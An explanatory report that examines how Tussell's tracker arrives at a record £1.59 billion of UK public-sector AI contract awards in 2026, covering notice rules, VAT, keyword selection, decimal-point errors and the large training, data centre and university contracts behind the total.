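# The UK public sector's record £1.59 billion of AI contracts in 2026

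## What was reported, and what does a contract award mean?

Public procurement is how government departments, councils, hospitals, universities and other public bodies buy goods, services and building work from outside suppliers. In the UK, these bodies have to publish online notices about their larger contracts, naming the winner and giving a value. Tussell, a procurement data firm, collects these notices and uses them to compile the AI Procurement Tracker (the tracker), a regularly updated web page with running totals for contracts related to artificial intelligence.

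*UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that UK public bodies had awarded 554 AI-related contracts, worth a combined £1.59 billion, between the start of the year and 12 October. Piggott called this a record by both number and value.

A chart further down the same page gives £1.54 billion for the same 554 contracts. Tussell does not explain the £50 million difference, which is about 3% of the total. Its cumulative figure of £5.2 billion since January 2018 fits either value, because the chart's yearly values add up to £5.16 billion with the lower 2026 figure and £5.21 billion with the higher one. The yearly contract counts add up to Tussell's cumulative count of 2,224, so only the contract values are inconsistent. Both 2026 figures are well above the chart's £1.18 billion for 2025.

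### Who Tussell is, and whose contracts it counts

Tussell sells procurement data to companies that bid for public work. Its subscribers get tenders, contracts, invoice data and the contact details of officials who make buying decisions. The tracker is free to read and also advertises Tussell's services. Immediately after the 2026 total, it explains what the growth means for suppliers and invites them to get in touch. Tussell gains if companies believe the market is growing, so its totals are worth checking, but there is little reason to dismiss them because the underlying notices are public.

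Checking them contract by contract is harder. Tussell offers a sample of contracts from the second quarter of 2025 on the download page for its *AI Procurement Tracker*, and asks anyone who wants the full dataset to contact its press officer. An outsider can search the official websites for AI contracts but cannot confirm from published material which 554 Tussell selected. Its keyword filter selects contracts with AI-related words, products or company names in the title or description.

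News headlines tend to attribute the tracker's totals to "the government", as in Computing's 2025 story *UK government has awarded £573m in AI contracts this year*. *Revealed*, a story on the website of the local radio station Vibe 107.6, described an earlier total of £3.35 billion as "the overall spend by government departments". The same story listed a £259 million contract between Init, a German transport technology company, and Transport for London, which is the capital's transport authority and not a government department.

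The tracker covers the whole public sector. Piggott's list of its ten largest buyers since 2018 includes Blackpool Council (£300 million), Transport for London (£259 million), the University of Bristol (£189 million) and the University of York (£92 million). These four total £840 million, about a sixth of everything the tracker has counted since 2018. The word "spend" is also wrong, as following a purchase from start to finish shows.

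### From advertisement to payment

The Procurement Act 2023 sets the rules for most public purchases. It took effect on 24 February 2025 and replaced four older sets of regulations. Buyers must publish a series of notices as a purchase proceeds on Find a Tender, the government website known in the legislation as the central digital platform.

Suppose a council wants software to sort residents' letters and draft replies. In September 2025 it publishes a tender notice, an advertisement inviting suppliers to bid. It then compares the bids and picks one.

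On Monday 12 January 2026, the council publishes a contract award notice naming the winner. At this point the council is announcing that it intends to sign a contract and has not yet bought anything. According to the UK government's *Contract award notices and standstill*, a buyer must then wait at least eight working days so that other suppliers can raise concerns or challenge the decision. The earliest the council can sign is 22 January.

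After signing, the council has 30 days to publish a contract details notice, which confirms that the contract exists and gives its value and dates. If the contract is worth more than £5 million, the council must also publish a copy within 90 days, with redactions where the law allows them. It normally also has to list three performance indicators, which it will use to judge the supplier.

After that the supplier sets up the software and sends invoices, and the council pays them over several years.

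The tracker counts the purchase once, at its full value, when the contract is awarded. Tussell describes its data as "awarded contracts" but does not specify whether it takes the date and value from the contract award notice or the contract details notice. Under the old rules, a contract award notice reported a contract that the buyer had already signed, as the UK government's *Guidance Contract Award Notices and Standstill* explains. The contract details notice now does this, and the looser term "award notice" covers both. For most contracts, the choice of notice makes little difference to an annual total, but it could move a contract awarded in December and signed in January from one year to the next. Either way, the purchase enters the tracker before the buyer has paid most of the money.

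The public record of payments is much less complete. Since 1 April 2026 the Act has required buyers to publish, every quarter, each payment of more than £30,000 under a public contract, linked to that contract. The UK government's *Guidance* (2026) on contract payment information limits the duty to purchases that began on or after that date. The invented council advertised in September 2025, so it never has to publish its payments in this form. Smaller payments are also exempt, so a buyer that pays the same supplier £20,000 a month does not have to report any of those payments, whatever the yearly total. The first reports were due by 29 July 2026, and the UK government warned that buyers might have little or nothing to put in them.

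Older rules on publishing expenditure still apply, such as the one under which central government bodies publish spending over £25,000. The new duty is meant to link each payment to a particular contract. That link is needed to work out how much of the £1.59 billion buyers have paid so far, but it does not yet exist for most of the contracts in the total. Tussell collects invoice data for its customers, but the tracker's total comes from awards.

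In *The UK Procurement Act one year on* (2026), the Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for open procurement data, examined the new system after its first year. Tender notices and contract details notices dominated the published data, though other types, including notices for direct awards and terminations, were becoming more common. Buyers are therefore publishing plenty of information about what they advertise and sign, but so far much less about what happens afterwards.

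### What the contract value includes

The contract value is the amount the buyer enters in the notice, which is an estimate or a ceiling for the contract's whole life. Under the UK government's *Guidance* on contract details notices, buyers must enter the maximum value, including any options, such as a right to extend the contract for another two years. They may also add a minimum value. If a buyer never takes up an option, the final value reported when the contract ends can be lower than the value in the original notice.

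Suppose the council's contract is valued at £12 million before VAT. Of this, £8 million is the expected cost of the software from 2026 to 2029, and £4 million is for an optional two-year extension. Residents send fewer letters than the council forecast, so it pays £7 million over the four years. It decides not to extend the contract.

| Year | Added to a total of awards | Paid by the council |
|---|---:|---:|
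| 2026 | £12 million | £1 million |
| 2027 | £0 | £2 million |
| 2028 | £0 | £2 million |
| 2029 | £0 | £2 million |
| **Total** | **£12 million** | **£7 million** |

The council correctly published a maximum of £12 million, and a total of contract awards for 2026 correctly includes that amount. Treating it as spending in 2026 would overstate that spending by £11 million, and treating it as the eventual cost would overstate that cost by £5 million. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for real AI contracts. Some buyers will spend the full value of a contract, and some will later agree changes that raise it.

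Value added tax (VAT), a sales tax with a standard rate of 20%, creates another ambiguity. The council's £12 million becomes £14.4 million with VAT, and both amounts can appear in the same notice. Find a Tender lists a real example, a contract for a Centre for AI Measurement signed on 21 January 2026, which is worth £10.5 million without VAT and £12.6 million with it. Tussell does not specify which value it adds up.

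Work on that contract began on 1 April 2026 and continues until 31 March 2030, but a count by award date puts its whole value in 2026. The tracker probably includes it, since "AI" is in the title, but this can't be confirmed without Tussell's full list.

### Frameworks, direct awards and concessions

Many public bodies buy through a framework agreement, which is a standing list of approved suppliers. Suppliers compete once for a place on the list, and public bodies can then buy from them without a full new tender. Each such contract is called a call-off. A framework has its own contract details notice, but buyers pay only under the call-offs.

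Even for a call-off, the Government Commercial Agency, the government's central purchasing body, tells buyers to publish a contract award notice before signing the contract and a contract details notice within 30 days after signing. In the second notice, the buyer must state whether the suppliers on the framework competed for the work and, if they did not, explain why it thought no further competition was necessary.

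In a direct award, the buyer gives the contract to a chosen supplier without a competition and publishes no tender notice. Instead, the buyer must publish a transparency notice before making the award, according to *Module 2*, a UK government training document on transparency. When it later publishes the contract details notice, it must also identify the legal ground for skipping a competition. The Centre for AI Measurement contract was a direct award.

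In a concession, unlike an ordinary purchase, the supplier invests its own money in an asset and earns it back by running that asset, for example by charging its users. The value in the notice may therefore include a lot of money that the public body will never pay, so a large concession can raise a total of awards by far more than it costs the taxpayer. Buyers must publish a contract details notice for a concession, as they do for other contracts, but the new duty to publish payments does not apply.

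### The government's answer to Parliament

There is no official total to check Tussell's figure against. On 9 March 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Lopez*, the MP Julia Lopez asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the total value of AI-related contracts awarded by all government departments since July 2024. She also asked what proportions had gone to firms headquartered in the UK and to firms based elsewhere.

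Ian Murray, a minister in the department, replied on 16 March. His two-paragraph answer, reproduced in full in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), contains no total, estimate or proportions. He wrote that details of central government contracts above £12,000 were on Contracts Finder, an older public website, if the purchase began before 24 February 2025, and that contracts under the new Act were on Find a Tender, with the winning supplier's name.

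The information was public, but Lopez would have had to search two websites, decide which contracts counted as AI and add up the values herself. Tussell does this work for the tracker. Even a complete answer to her question would have covered less of the public sector than the tracker does, because she asked only about government departments.

An earlier answer in the House of Lords helps to explain why Murray gave no figure. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the department "does not collate spending on AI procurement across all government departments" and that each department is responsible for tracking its own costs (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

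One department, the Ministry of Defence, did give a count. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, stated in January 2026 that it had awarded two AI contracts since 5 July 2024. Piggott ranks the ministry second among all public buyers of AI, with £604 million of contracts since 2018. The two statements cover different periods, so they do not strictly conflict. But Pollard added that many more of the ministry's contracts contained elements of AI and that the ministry did not classify them as AI contracts (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026).

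## How are AI contracts identified and valued?

The keyword filter is only one step in compiling the tracker. Piggott describes the method in a short note at the end of the page but does not list the keywords.

In February 2025, Surrey and Borders Partnership NHS Foundation Trust awarded a small contract for software that uses a camera to monitor patients' vital signs and movements.

1. Tussell collects the trust's notice, along with notices for every other kind of purchase.
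2. It searches the title and description for its keywords. Piggott's summary of this purchase includes "computer vision" and "machine learning", and a single match is enough.
3. It takes the value in the notice, here £171,000, and counts all of it, even if only part of the contract is for AI.
4. It assigns the contract to a year, here 2025.
5. It uses ChatGPT, with human oversight, to sort the contracts it has kept into themes.

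The themes include image recognition, machine learning, automation and research into AI. Piggott called the sorting an experiment. Some themes overlap (most image recognition is also machine learning), so the value of any one theme is only a rough guide. Mistakes in the sorting do not affect the £1.59 billion total, because Tussell chooses the contracts before they are sorted. Piggott describes the data as "fact-checked", but the only human check he mentions in his note is of the themes.

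Most contracts are easy to assign to a year, but the choice matters a lot for a few large ones. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) is a notice for £240.6 million of data analysis software from Palantir, an American company. The ministry signed the contract on 30 December 2025 and published the notice on 23 January 2026. Tussell's database records both the award date and the publication date, and the tracker counts awards, so this contract probably belongs to 2025, although its publication date would put it in 2026. Its value equals about 15% of the reported 2026 total.

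### How narrow is the definition?

Piggott accepts that deciding what is and isn't AI is "highly subjective". He defends Tussell's definition as "prudently narrow" because it relies on explicitly AI-related keywords, and adds that the firm may change its approach as it learns more.

Tussell's definition is narrower than that of a competitor, Tracker Intelligence, which is unrelated to Tussell's own tracker. Tracker Intelligence's *The UK public sector data and AI market committed £17.24 billion* (2026) covers October 2025 to April 2026, and its total includes cloud computing, software and data analysis as well as AI. Defence made up £12.83 billion of that, almost all from one Ministry of Defence award to IBM. The remaining £4.41 billion is nearly three times what Tussell counted in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

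But a contract found with a short list of keywords may not be mainly for AI. *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (Horton, 2025) lists a £35 million contract between National Highways, which runs England's main roads, and the consultancy Deloitte. The contract supports the agency's Chief Data Office and mentions AI as an example of where new skills might help. Piggott highlights a £95,400 College of Policing contract for guidance on developing and using an AI tool that assesses the risk of knife crime. That contract is clearly about AI, but it pays for guidance rather than the tool itself.

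By contrast, the notice for the largest contract in the tracker's history contains no AI-related term, only a request for "supercomputing capability". The notice, *Supercomputing 2020+* (2021), is from the Met Office, the national weather service, and covers a ten-year, £1.03 billion supercomputer service from Microsoft. Piggott counts the contract as AI because the Met Office will use AI to improve its forecasts over time.

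That is a reasonable argument for including it, but it depends on knowledge from outside the notice. Perhaps "supercomputing" is on Tussell's list, or perhaps someone added the contract by hand. The name "Microsoft" is a less likely explanation, because public bodies buy Microsoft products all the time and the tracker had found only 1,131 contracts of any kind by the end of February 2025. This contract makes up about a fifth of the £5.2 billion that Tussell has counted since 2018.

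### The measurement laboratories

The filter can also pick up contracts that have almost nothing to do with AI. In May 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a batch of award notices for the National Measurement System, a group of DSIT-funded laboratories that maintain the UK's standards of measurement. The notices repeat the same long description. One sentence mentions artificial intelligence, alongside quantum computing and internet-connected devices, as an example of a new technology that calls for new ways of measuring. Most of the rest is about manufacturing, pollution, healthcare and security.

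DSIT (2025) used this description in its award notice for the Government Chemist, which settles scientific disputes about food and animal feed. Another DSIT notice for the same programme, published in October 2025, described the actual work and did not mention AI.

LGC, formerly the Laboratory of the Government Chemist, does this work. It ranks fifth among AI suppliers in the tracker, with £284 million.

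Another of the laboratories, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), has £111 million in the tracker. Some of that may be for real AI work, since NPL has the Centre for AI Measurement contract, which Find a Tender lists at £12.6 million with VAT. That would still leave about £98 million unexplained. The May 2025 batch included an NPL contract for DSIT on advanced manufacturing and materials, worth £22.9 million with VAT, and DSIT awarded NPL another £19 million for Programme Excellence. These may be part of the £111 million, but Tussell has not published a breakdown.

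Later changes in wording show how much can depend on that one sentence. In February 2026, DSIT edited its May 2025 notice for NPL's work on energy and the environment. It replaced the old description with an account of how it had looked for other suppliers, which removed the reference to AI. DSIT used similar wording for a new contract with the same title, running from April 2026 to March 2029. It valued this contract at £362.8 million excluding VAT and £435.3 million including VAT.

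Either value is more than three times NPL's total in the tracker, so Tussell has apparently left the new contract out. That seems right for a contract on energy and the environment. But if the department had reused its old description, the filter would have found "artificial intelligence", and the tracker's total for 2026 could have been £435 million higher, even though the laboratory's work would have been the same.

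### A missing decimal point

A second problem with LGC's £284 million is that DSIT published three notices for the Government Chemist contract in 2025, each with a different value including VAT, although the value excluding VAT was the same in all three.

| Notice | First published | Without VAT | With VAT |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Transparency notice | 12 May 2025 | £1,952,526 | £1,952,526 |
| Contract award notice | 19 May 2025 | £1,952,526 | £234,303,120 |
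| Contract details notice, latest version | 16 October 2025 | £1,952,526 | £2,343,031.20 |

With VAT at 20%, the correct value is £2,343,031.20 (£1,952,526 × 1.2). Without the decimal point, that becomes £234,303,120, a hundred times too large. In the earlier transparency notice, DSIT had repeated the value without VAT. The October notice is correct, but DSIT's notice history lists no correction to the May award notice.

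DSIT made the same mistake in another award to LGC, for chemical and biological measurement, published on the same day in May. It gave the value as £9,855,714 without VAT and £1,182,685,680 with VAT, when the second figure should have been about £11.8 million. DSIT left out the decimal point again in October, when it published the contract details notice for that programme with a value of £1,218,685,680. Six minutes later, it replaced the notice with a corrected version at £12.2 million.

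Such a mistake in the notice for a third laboratory contract reached Tussell's database. The National Engineering Laboratory won a flow measurement contract worth £9,231,213 before VAT. Adding VAT gives £11,077,455.60, or £1,107,745,560 without the decimal point. Tussell lists the contract at £1.11 billion. DSIT corrected the notice in August 2025, noting that it had changed the value including VAT.

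The AI totals don't seem to include the billion-pound mistakes, perhaps because somebody at Tussell noticed them. In July 2025 Computing reported, from Tussell's data, that public bodies had awarded £573 million of AI contracts so far that year, which is too little to include either mistake. The total did include the smaller mistake. Computing reported that the largest AI contract of the year was worth more than £234 million and had gone to LGC.

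Computing reported that the £573 million had already passed the £468 million for the whole of 2024. But with the Government Chemist contract at its correct value, the total falls to about £341 million, well below the 2024 total.

It is harder to tell whether the mistake is still in the tracker, but LGC's published laboratory awards add up to almost exactly the amount we would expect if it is. Those awards include a new contract, announced by DSIT in August 2026, that covers both of LGC's programmes.

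| LGC contract | Value with the mistake | Corrected value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Government Chemist, 2025 | £234.3 million | £2.3 million |
| Chemical and biological measurement, 2025 | £12.2 million | £12.2 million |
| Both programmes, August 2026 | £36.8 million | £36.8 million |
| **Total** | **£283.3 million** | **£51.3 million** |

Both columns of the middle row use the corrected value from the latest version of DSIT's notice. The first total is less than £1 million below the tracker's £284 million.

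This is consistent with Tussell still counting the mistake but does not prove it. The August 2026 description covers the search for other suppliers and contains no AI-related words, so the filter should not have selected that contract. Its £36.8 million value may also exclude VAT, and adding VAT would take the total to about £291 million.

LGC has many other public contracts that could account for part of the £284 million. Stotles' *LGC Ltd*, a page on a site that republishes procurement notices, links the company to 92 awards. They include training for public analysts, work on genetically modified organisms and a 2026/27 contract for SBRI Healthcare, an NHS programme that funds new medical technology. The list doesn't give the contracts' values. Some of them might replace the £36.8 million in the sum above, but without the mistake LGC would need more than £230 million of other AI contracts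 to rank where it does. The mistake is a much simpler explanation, particularly as Tussell's data included it in July 2025.

Tussell could easily settle the question, because its second-quarter sample covers 19 May 2025 and should show whether the contract is there and at what value. If the mistake is still in the tracker, the total for 2025 should be about £950 million instead of £1.18 billion, which would make the increase in 2026 look larger.

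### A large AI contract that seems to be missing

In May 2026, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, announced a £175 million contract with Quantexa, a British software company. The contract is meant to modernise HMRC's systems and increase its AI capabilities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Gives Quantexa £175 Million for Tax System, AI Upgrades* (2026). It runs until March 2034, and HMRC can extend it for up to two years. Quantexa (2026) called it a ten-year partnership and a "Sovereign Data and AI Transformation".

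The official description, reproduced in Stotles' *Entity Resolution Service*, covers "Entity Resolution software" and related professional services. Entity resolution means working out which records refer to the same person, company or address. For example, a tax authority might need to know whether the J. Smith on a tax return is the John Smith who owns a company. The description doesn't contain "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or any other obvious AI term.

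HMRC is not among the tracker's ten largest buyers since 2018, even though its Quantexa contract alone is worth well over the £89 million needed for tenth place. The contract is therefore missing from the total, unless Tussell has recorded it under another buyer or at a much lower value. Including it would raise the 2026 total by 11%, to about £1.77 billion.

It is debatable whether HMRC's purchase should count as an AI contract. Software can match records with fairly simple rules, and suppliers have good commercial reasons to describe their products as AI. But HMRC also described the purchase as a way to increase its AI capabilities, and Tussell has included contracts with weaker connections to AI.

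The description of the Ministry of Defence's contract with Palantir doesn't mention AI either. It refers to "data analytics capabilities" that support military decisions. Yet in Tussell's tracker, the ministry is the second-largest buyer, and Palantir was the second-largest supplier when Horton reported on it in 2025, so Tussell has probably put Palantir's name on its keyword list. Quantexa also sells software that links and analyses information from many systems, but its name is apparently not on the list, or was not when Tussell ran the search.

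The filter can use company names to find AI contracts with vague descriptions. But it may count one purchase and miss a similar one because Tussell has heard of only one of the suppliers. It is most likely to miss contracts with new companies.

### The London bus contract

Even when the filter picks a contract that involves AI, the value can be misleading. In March 2024, Transport for London (TfL) chose Init to replace iBus, the system that tracks London's buses. TfL's *New generation of iBus set to enhance bus travel in London* (2024) announced a £160 million contract over ten years. Two days later, the award notice, TfL's *ICT13013* (2024), gave the total as £259,050,312 excluding VAT, which is the figure the tracker uses.

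TfL did not explain the £99 million difference. The most likely reason is that the notice includes options to extend the services by up to ten years, while the announcement covers only the first ten years, so both values could be correct.

The notice's figures also don't add up. It divides the contract into equipment on the buses, at £135,456,985, and central computer services, at £123,456,985. Both amounts end in the same six digits, and the second begins with 123456, which looks like someone typing the number keys in order. Together they come to £136,342 less than the stated total. The gap is tiny for a contract this size, but it suggests that the two values may not be exact.

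Very little of the description is about AI. Init will install and maintain equipment on the vehicles, work out where they are, predict when they will arrive and provide announcements for passengers. It will also supply the data that TfL uses to calculate payments to bus companies. TfL explicitly mentions AI only at the end of the general description, where it writes that the system will be able to support "the introduction of AI based decision support tools", so these are tools that TfL might add later.

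Most of the £259 million is for a vehicle-tracking system, although bus arrival predictions could involve machine learning and the notice also mentions video analytics, which often uses it. Tussell has no practical way to separate out the AI, because TfL does not price it separately. Counting the whole contract is at least simple and consistent, but it means Tussell's tracker measures the value of contracts connected with AI, which can be far more than the value of the AI in them.

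### Does the total include VAT?

The missing decimal points help to show whether Tussell's values include VAT, because they make it obvious which number it copied.

| Contract | Notice, without VAT | Notice, with VAT | Value in Tussell's data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Met Office supercomputer, 2021 | £1,033.7 million | Not given | £1.03 billion |
| TfL bus tracking, 2024 | £259.1 million | Not given | £259 million |
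| Flow measurement, 2025 | £9.2 million | £1,107.7 million (inferred mistake) | £1.11 billion |
| Government Chemist, 2025 | £2.0 million | £234.3 million (mistake) | Over £234 million |

The notices for the Met Office and TfL contracts used a form that predates the Procurement Act 2023 and gives the total value without VAT. Tussell's database entry for the supercomputer matches that value. Notices under the new Act show the value with and without VAT. Tussell must have copied the value with VAT for the two laboratory contracts, since the inflated numbers appeared nowhere else.

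This suggests that the tracker records older contracts without VAT and newer ones with it. Four contracts are a small sample, and the two newer ones come from the same department and the same week. But databases typically copy a particular field automatically, so Tussell probably treats other new notices the same way.

This would make recent years look larger. A contract worth £100 million before VAT would have added £100 million to the tracker in 2021, but would add £120 million in 2026. With VAT included, the Met Office's supercomputer would have counted as £1.24 billion, about £207 million more than it did.

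If every 2026 value included VAT at 20%, the £1.59 billion would be £1.33 billion without it, and the lower total of £1.54 billion from Tussell's chart would be £1.28 billion. The real effect must be smaller, because purchases that began before the new Act took effect can still use the older notices, and some buyers enter the same value with and without VAT. The Ministry of Defence did this for the Palantir contract, entering £240.6 million for both.

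VAT therefore cannot explain the whole increase from 2025 to 2026. Even £1.28 billion is more than the tracker's £1.18 billion for 2025, and many of the 2025 contracts probably include VAT too. VAT matters more for comparisons with 2024 and earlier, when nearly all the large contracts would have entered the tracker without it.

### Two totals for 2025

Tussell has published two different counts of AI contracts for 2025. Its tracker shows 520 contracts worth £1.18 billion, while *Public Sector AI Market Analysis 2026* (Pollard, 2026) reports 435 worth £699 million. Neither page explains the difference.

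Late notices do not explain the difference, because SUPC (2026), a purchasing consortium for universities, had quoted the tracker's total for 2025 as £1.17 billion more than two weeks before Pollard's figures appeared on 23 February 2026. VAT could not explain all of it either. If the market report left out VAT, adding 20% to every contract would bring its total to only £839 million.

A shorter keyword list could easily explain the 85 missing contracts, but it explains the difference in total value less convincingly. The contracts in the market report are worth £1.6 million each on average. The 85 others would have to average £5.7 million, so probably either a few of them are very large or Tussell valued some of the same contracts very differently.

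Two contracts already described could explain the gap of about £471 million between the two counts in February. Correcting the Government Chemist mistake would reduce the tracker's total by £232 million. Moving the Palantir contract to 2026, when the Ministry of Defence published its notice, would reduce it by another £240.6 million, making £472.6 million in all.

The match is striking but may be a coincidence. These two changes would remove only one contract from the 2025 count, because the Government Chemist contract would remain at its correct value. For them to explain the match, the other 84 contracts would have to be worth almost nothing, or other changes would have to offset their value.

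Computing's figures add a little support to the idea that Tussell corrected the Government Chemist contract in the market report. If Pollard's £699 million still included the mistake, and he selected contracts in the same way as the July count, public bodies would have awarded only £126 million of AI contracts after 15 July. With the mistake removed from both totals, the awards would be about £341 million before that date and £358 million after it. This pattern is more believable, though it doesn't help explain the difference in the number of contracts.

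Tussell's totals for earlier years can change too. Computing's list of the five largest AI suppliers in July 2025 did not include Init, but Horton ranked it third by early September, although TfL had signed its contract with Init in March 2024. The total for 2024 also rose, from £468 million in Computing's story to about £579 million by February 2026, a figure calculated from SUPC's report of a 102% increase to £1.17 billion.

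Adding the Init contract to 2024 would have raised that year's total by £259 million, more than twice the actual increase of £111 million. So Tussell may also have removed other contracts or changed their values, or it may have given journalists a different selection from the one in the tracker. A comparison between two years is more reliable if both figures come from the same edition.

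## Which contracts make up the £1.59 billion?

Almost half of the 2026 total seems to come from two purchases that are not mainly for AI: training for civil servants, and a data centre that a private company plans to build beside Blackpool Airport.

Tussell has not published its list of 554 contracts, so the breakdown here is an inference from the tracker's rankings. Piggott gives the combined value of AI contracts since 2018 for each of the ten largest suppliers and the ten largest buyers. Some of those totals come from earlier years, such as Microsoft's £1.03 billion for the Met Office supercomputer in 2021 and Init's £259 million for the London bus contract in 2024. Five other totals are close to the value of awards that public bodies made in 2026.

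| Supplier or buyer | Total in the tracker since 2018 | Award in 2026, with VAT |
|---|---:|---:|
| KPMG (supplier) | £320 million | £319.2 million |
| EY (supplier) | £146 million | £136.8 million |
| Cabinet Office (buyer) | £489 million | £456 million |
| Hochtief (supplier) | £300 million | £300 million |
| Blackpool Council (buyer) | £300 million | £300 million |

Apart from their 2026 awards, KPMG has only about £1 million in the tracker, and Hochtief and Blackpool Council have almost nothing. Tussell very probably counted these awards, because otherwise it would have had to find other AI contracts with the same suppliers and buyers for almost exactly the same amounts.

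### Training for civil servants

In August 2026 the Cabinet Office, the department that manages the civil service, awarded training contracts to KPMG and EY, two of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms. KPMG could receive up to £319.2 million and EY up to £136.8 million (Dunton, 2026, *Ministers agree £456m contracts for civil service training*). The training runs from September 2026 to March 2028, according to Eastern Eye, and departments, agencies and many other central government bodies can use it.

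The KPMG and EY contracts are a stopgap while the government sets up a new training school for civil servants. The coalition government scrapped the National School of Government in 2012, and in January 2026 Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, announced a successor, the National School of Government and Public Services. The Cabinet Office's *P12819*, an early notice to possible suppliers from September 2026, sets out the plan for the school, which is to train about 558,000 civil servants. The Cabinet Office will run the main operations and standard courses itself instead of paying a large company to manage everything, but it will still buy specialist teaching and coaching from universities and smaller firms. It wants this arrangement in place by April 2028, just after the contracts end.

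The official description of the contracts mentions AI once, in a sentence about the National School. According to Stotles' *Centralised Civil Service Learning and Training Services*, a copy of the award notice, the school will provide training "including in priorities such as digital and artificial intelligence, leadership and management". That mention is probably why the tracker includes the £456 million. It describes what the future school will teach, and only indirectly what KPMG and EY will teach before it opens, but a keyword filter can't detect that difference.

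Some of the training will be about AI. Dunton reported that the contracts cover "priority skills" such as AI. Eastern Eye reported that departments will approach the two firms when they need training, which could include AI skills. But nobody seems to have published an estimate of AI's share. The Cabinet Office may not have one, since the share depends on what departments order over the next year and a half. If a tenth of the training were about AI, that part would be worth at most about £46 million.

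KPMG's total in the tracker is another reason for doubt. Both firms already had Cabinet Office contracts for the same services, due to expire in January 2027, which the new contracts replace. Yet KPMG has only about £1 million in the tracker besides its new award, so Tussell apparently did not count the firm's earlier training contract as AI, probably because the notice contained none of Tussell's keywords. If so, civil service training was counted as AI procurement in 2026 because the Cabinet Office described it differently.

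Part of the £456 million is not for extra training, because the new contracts replace existing ones. The new contracts last 19 months but, as Dunton reported, extend the existing arrangements by only 14. The government already had contracts with the same two firms for the other five months.

Stotles lists the award at £380 million, which is the value without VAT. Adding 20% gives £456 million:

| | Without VAT | VAT at 20% | With VAT |
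|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KPMG | £266 million | £53.2 million | £319.2 million |
| EY | £114 million | £22.8 million | £136.8 million |
| **Total** | **£380 million** | **£76 million** | **£456 million** |

The Cabinet Office describes the values in the notice as "estimates of the maximum value of each contract" and does not guarantee the firms any particular amount of work. If departments used the full amount, they would spend about £820 on training for each of the 558,000 civil servants, across all subjects from leadership to AI.

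Much of the press coverage of the award also relied on Tussell's data. International Accounting Bulletin, summarising a Financial Times story based on that data, reported that the £456 million deal was the largest with Big Four firms since Tussell's records began in 2012. This is good evidence that Tussell recorded the award with VAT. The coverage was mostly about whether the deal broke Labour's 2024 promise to halve spending on consultants. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told Dunton that the contracts were "for training services, not consultancy".

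### A data centre in Blackpool

Silicon Sands is a planned campus of data centres and technology companies next to Blackpool Airport. In November 2025 the council advertised for a company to "invest, develop and operate" the first data centre and some offices. The winner would also have to connect the data centre to a proposed heat network, so that its waste heat could warm other buildings on the site. In July 2026 the council chose Hochtief Data Centre Partner UK, part of the German construction group Hochtief. Morby reports in *Hochtief bags £250m Blackpool Silicon Sands data centre* that the company beat two rivals, EdgeSynergies and Deep Green Technologies.

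Blackpool Council's advertisement, *Phase 1* (2025), gives an estimated value of £250 million excluding VAT and £300 million including it. The tracker lists £300 million for both the council and Hochtief, so Tussell seems to have used the value including VAT here too.

The £300 million data centre contract is a concession, in which the council provides the land on a 250-year lease and Hochtief pays for what is built on it. Clough (2026) reported in *Blackpool Council chooses supplier for £250m Silicone Sands contract* that the private sector would meet all the investment, construction and running costs. Public money helped put the site together, including £2 million from Lancashire's devolution deal, which is less than 1% of the amount in the tracker.

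The connection with AI is also weak. The council mentions AI only once in the advertisement, where it hopes that better digital infrastructure will attract technology companies, "including start-ups operating in AI systems". It scored bids on price, quality, social value, technical innovation, sustainability and job creation, with no separate score for AI. Hochtief's future customers may well run AI software in the building, but the description does not require the company to provide any.

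Blackpool Council used stronger language in a smaller contract for advisers on the same project. *Multi-disciplinary technical support in relation to the Blackpool Silicon Sands Initiative* (2026) describes an "AI-ready, net-zero data centre campus". The filter should have found that contract too. If it did, the contract can be worth no more than about £500,000, because Blackpool's total still rounds to £300 million to the nearest million.

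It isn't clear how the council arrived at £250 million. When it announced the planning application for the first phase, the reported cost was £60 million to £80 million, about a quarter to a third of the concession's value, according to Place North West's *Hochtief lands £250m Silicon Sands concession*. This was for a 6-megawatt data centre of 34,000 square feet and 20,000 square feet of offices.

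Perhaps the lower figure covers the building and the higher one also includes computers, maintenance and electricity. The council may also have estimated what Hochtief could earn from the site over many years. The length of the contract is confusing too, because the advertisement gives a term of three years from June 2026, a lease of 250 years, and an end date of 14 June 2099. According to the award notice, reproduced in Stotles' *Phase 1*, the end date is in 2099 because Find a Tender doesn't accept end dates after that year.

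The council may not have signed the contract yet. In July, Clough wrote that the agreement was provisional and still needed final approvals. Morby reported that the standstill period would run until 4 August and that the council expected to sign from 1 October. There seems to have been no public report of a signature since then.

Tussell's 2026 total runs to 12 October. Unless the council signed the contract in the first twelve days of October, Tussell counted it before it was signed. This suggests that Tussell takes at least some contracts from the contract award notice, which buyers now publish before signing, rather than from the later contract details notice. If the deal fell through, Tussell would have to spot this and remove £300 million from the total.

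### A third large award

The training contracts and the Blackpool concession add up to £756 million, including £126 million of VAT. That is about 48% of the £1.59 billion, or 49% of the lower £1.54 billion total in Tussell's chart.

The University of York probably made the next-largest award. The tracker lists £92 million for the university, and Stotles' *University of York* lists a contract of exactly that value with FutureLearn, an online education company. The university consulted possible suppliers in February 2026, and Tenderbase (2026) gives estimated contract dates of June 2026 to June 2031.

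York wants FutureLearn to help expand its online degrees. Most of the description is about marketing and recruiting students around the world. The university will continue to lead the teaching. AI appears at the end of a list of possible later developments, after new master's degrees and short courses. York might use it to help develop courses, assess students and give them feedback.

This match is slightly less certain than the other two. Stotles shows the training contracts and the Blackpool concession without VAT. If it does the same for York, the tracker should list about £110 million for the university, not £92 million. York may have entered the same amount with and without VAT, as the Ministry of Defence did for its Palantir contract.

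If all three matches are right, the 2026 total divides up like this:

| Purchase | Value in the tracker | Share of £1.59 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Civil service training, KPMG and EY | £456 million | 29% |
| Silicon Sands data centre, Hochtief | £300 million | 19% |
| University of York online degrees, FutureLearn | £92 million | 6% |
| Roughly 550 other contracts | £742 million | 47% |

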